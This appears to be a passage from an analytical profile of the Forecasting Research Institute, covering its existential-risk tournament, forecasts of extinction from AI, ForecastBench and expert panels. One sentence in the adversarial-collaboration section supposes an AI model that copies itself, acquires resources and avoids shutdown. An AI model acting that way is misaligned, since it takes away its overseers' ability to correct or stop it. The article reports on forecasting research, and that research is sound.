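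FRI could let an independent reviewer examine the cases in confidence and publish a verdict. The reviewer would need to ask the officials and companies what they had planned before seeing the forecasts and what they did afterwards. Rosenberg has promised a fuller account of FRI's impact, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

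## How did its research move toward AI?

AI was already the largest subject of the XPT in 2022, before FRI launched. The sign-up form from Phil Tetlock's research team, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed AI as one of four subjects, along with biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war. But the organisers wrote more questions about AI than about subjects such as climate change, and chose experts to match. Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. The other 15 studied long-run risks in general.

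### The tournament of 2022

Before the XPT, estimates of the risk of human extinction were mostly individual guesses, such as those the philosopher Toby Ord published in his book *The Precipice*. In a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described how he and Tetlock tried to improve on these guesses.

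The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team looked at other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants explained their forecasts and could revise them. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners got cash prizes.

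Every participant forecast the main risks to humanity for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. The organisers set aside money to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For more distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, rewarding people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post said that over 200 people took part, but its reports give 169. Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post reverses these figures, but it also includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 it counts. FRI hasn't explained why its totals differ. Dropouts can't be the reason, because the 169 include people who left early, and only 111 finished all four stages. About 500 people had applied, so the launch post probably counted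 some who accepted a place but contributed little or nothing.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 from Karger's interview and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. For AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in that subject.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
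|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed about natural causes such as asteroids, where the historical record gives forecasters a starting point, so the experts were not simply prone to high estimates. The two groups disagreed where there is no such record, and the gap in percentage points was widest for AI. Part of that gap may come from who volunteered. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

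Four months of debate did little to bring the groups together. The AI experts' median forecast of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger gives even this change little weight because news during the tournament may have changed people's forecasts. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

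Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. There is also a more mundane explanation. One participant recalled that experts and superforecasters had already been working for months by the time they met, and that nobody had to post in the forum.

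A separate survey of the public suggests that none of these numbers should be taken too literally. Several hundred people gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates. FRI then showed them the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up with different examples, several people chose the lowest number offered. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking in probabilities. But FRI had not tested this when Karger gave his interview, and even a much smaller effect would change the estimates a lot.

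The XPT found the largest disagreement over AI, which gave FRI a reason to concentrate on it. Its participants also thought AI deserved more attention. Hadshar reports that when FRI asked both groups to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.

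### Why people disagree about AI risk

Critics of the XPT said its participants had too many subjects to cover and hadn't engaged properly with the arguments about AI. Rosenberg answered with an adversarial collaboration on AI risk alone. FRI brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of them had given low forecasts in the XPT. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other people in effective altruism recommended the concerned participants.

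The two sides spent about eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant about 30. Their main question was the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years.

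The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The strict definition explains only part of this gap. When FRI asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humans within five years, the medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

FRI had hoped to find a crux, an early event whose outcome would bring the two sides together. Participants forecast dozens of events that might happen by 2030 and estimated how each would change their view of the risk. Learning the outcome of the most informative event would, on average, narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

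For example, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers concluded that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, so they didn't expect to change their minds.

Both groups expected very capable AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Besides existential catastrophe, these outcomes included the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will become dangerous.

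Karger concluded that the rest comes from long-range expectations and from general views of how fragile the world is, such as whether the Cold War came close to a nuclear disaster. He rejected the idea that the two sides had failed to understand each other. His explanation seems right for these 22 people, but FRI chose them because they disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from them how people in general form their views.

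For the conditional trees study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and their colleagues interviewed experts on AI risk to find early events worth asking about. The resulting questions were more informative than popular ones from existing forecasting sites. But the adversarial collaboration suggests that even good questions won't do much to change settled views.

### AI as a forecaster

FRI also began to study the use of AI to make forecasts. In September 2024 it launched ForecastBench, which tests how accurately AI models predict real events. A program collects questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates others from regularly updated data such as economic statistics and share prices. A question might be whether an interest rate will be higher on a certain date than it is now. Every question is about the future, so no model can have learned the answer in training.

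FRI scores the answers as outcomes become known, using the Brier score, where lower is better. Models enter at different times and face different questions, so FRI adjusts the scores for question difficulty. According to Longterm Wiki, FRI made a major update to the benchmark in October 2025 and opened it to outside entries. At that point, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

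FRI extended the trend and estimated that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from late 2025 to early 2028. The leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The gap has probably narrowed and may have closed, but the 2025 scores can't show whether it has.

Rosenberg says the prospect of AI catching up has interested senior US national security officials. He also thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. A policy researcher could then ask the exact question that mattered, using confidential documents, and get a detailed explanation with the answer. AI could also produce the huge numbers of conditional forecasts needed to find cruxes, work that people find tedious.

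### Expert panels on AI

In November 2025, FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), its largest attempt to follow opinion about AI over time. The panel started with 339 experts, including AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and people working at AI companies. FRI surveys them every month and plans to do so for three years.

The design avoids several weaknesses of the XPT. Karger thought the tournament had asked too many questions, recruited experts in a somewhat ad hoc way and lost too many of them over four months. Short surveys are easier for busy people to complete, and repeating them shows how opinion changes, as the Survey of Professional Forecasters has done for inflation and growth since the 1960s.

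In LEAP's early rounds, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or the car did in their time. The experts expected faster progress than the general public did, but slower than the heads of the leading AI companies predict. Rosenberg was surprised by how few experts in industry and policy shared the company leaders' view. FRI therefore has too few forecasters who hold that view to test it fairly against the other experts' view, and it plans to recruit more.

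For its study of AI and biological risk, FRI asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters how AI might change the chance of a large human-caused epidemic. They thought that more capable AI could raise the risk considerably, and that safeguards could remove much of the increase. The two groups largely agree here, unlike on extinction, so decision-makers can use the results without choosing which group to trust.

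The work on economics grew out of another disagreement in the XPT. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2–3%. The two groups were fairly close on what AI would be able to do, but differed more on how quickly such abilities would change the economy. For example, the experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050.

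FRI returned to the subject in the 2026 Chicago Fed working paper. Rosenberg wants studies like it to record the expectations of economists and others before governments make policy on AI's economic effects.

### The record of underestimating AI

By late 2025, FRI could check some of the XPT's forecasts against events. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. Four of these were about AI's results on tests of ability, which the participants had badly underestimated. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

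| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events that good forecasters give a 10% chance should sometimes happen. Four such surprises in the same direction suggest poor forecasting, but less strongly than four independent mistakes would, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all four. The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than there was by 2024.

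Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend or one that assumes no change. A year earlier, Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected muddled results, possibly with the experts ahead on AI, which is roughly what happened.

FRI was most disappointed to find that accuracy on these questions had almost no connection with people's views on extinction. The XPT was meant to show, among other things, whether the best short-range forecasters were more or less worried about the distant future, and so far they are neither. The superforecasters' poor record on AI is only a weak reason to doubt their low estimates of AI risk, because someone can misjudge AI's progress on a maths test and still be right about extinction. The next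 large set of answers is due in 2030.

Rosenberg has called typical experts' and superforecasters' accuracy on AI progress underwhelming. He says they have mostly underestimated what AI can do, with exceptions such as the results of studies of how much AI helps people with a task. He thinks documenting the error is useful, but he would rather be able to tell decision-makers whose forecasts to trust. FRI is therefore using LEAP to find its "Top AI forecasters". The plan is sensible, but people who did well during a period of fast progress may just be those who always expect fast progress. FRI will need to check whether they also notice when progress is slower than expected.

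### Work outside AI and the plans of 2022

FRI still does some work on other subjects. In 2024 it was surveying about 100 experts on nuclear risk, having chosen a survey over another long tournament after some participants dropped out of the XPT. Atanasov was leading a large experiment on how to get better forecasts of very unlikely events. The experiment used questions with known answers, such as the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, to see which ways of asking work best. This research would help with forecasting any rare risk, including those from AI.

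Of the four projects FRI announced in 2022, it clearly completed the conditional trees for AI risk. When it reviewed the XPT's accuracy, it still described the test for finding accurate forecasters as "coming soon". Atanasov, Tetlock and Karger have since published research on a faster way to find them. FRI has also made some progress on questions whose answers nobody can check. It used reciprocal scoring in the XPT, where people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

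FRI doesn't seem to have published anything it calls an epistemic audit. Its confidential work for companies and government agencies may serve the same purpose.

### Why AI?

FRI's profile on the effective altruism forum doesn't mention AI. It lists four research aims, all about methods, such as writing better questions and helping organisations make decisions. By spring 2026, Rosenberg was telling critics to judge FRI mostly on its AI projects and its work on automating forecasting, where most of its money had gone.

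He gives several reasons for the focus on AI. Serious researchers disagree widely about what the world will look like in 2030, so the next few years should show whose forecasts deserve trust. People who work on AI also tend to be comfortable with numbers and open to using forecasts. And he thinks measuring AI's progress and risks helps everyone else who works on AI policy or safety, because they need to know which dangers are large and which safeguards work.

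Funding also encouraged this shift, since Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme paid for several of FRI's projects. Funders have influenced what FRI studied in other ways too. The XPT covered risks from engineered pathogens only in a survey after the main tournament, because funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

Still, the interest in AI came before most of the money. Tetlock was already proposing forecasts of AI progress in 2016, and the XPT, which used money from other donors, put AI first among its subjects. FRI also seems to have spent much of its two general grants on AI, which looks more like a choice than a condition of the funding. But Tetlock made those proposals in a conversation with Open Philanthropy, and FRI's leaders and funders have shared many concerns from the start. Open Philanthropy probably didn't have to push FRI toward AI, but its money made the move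 much easier to afford.
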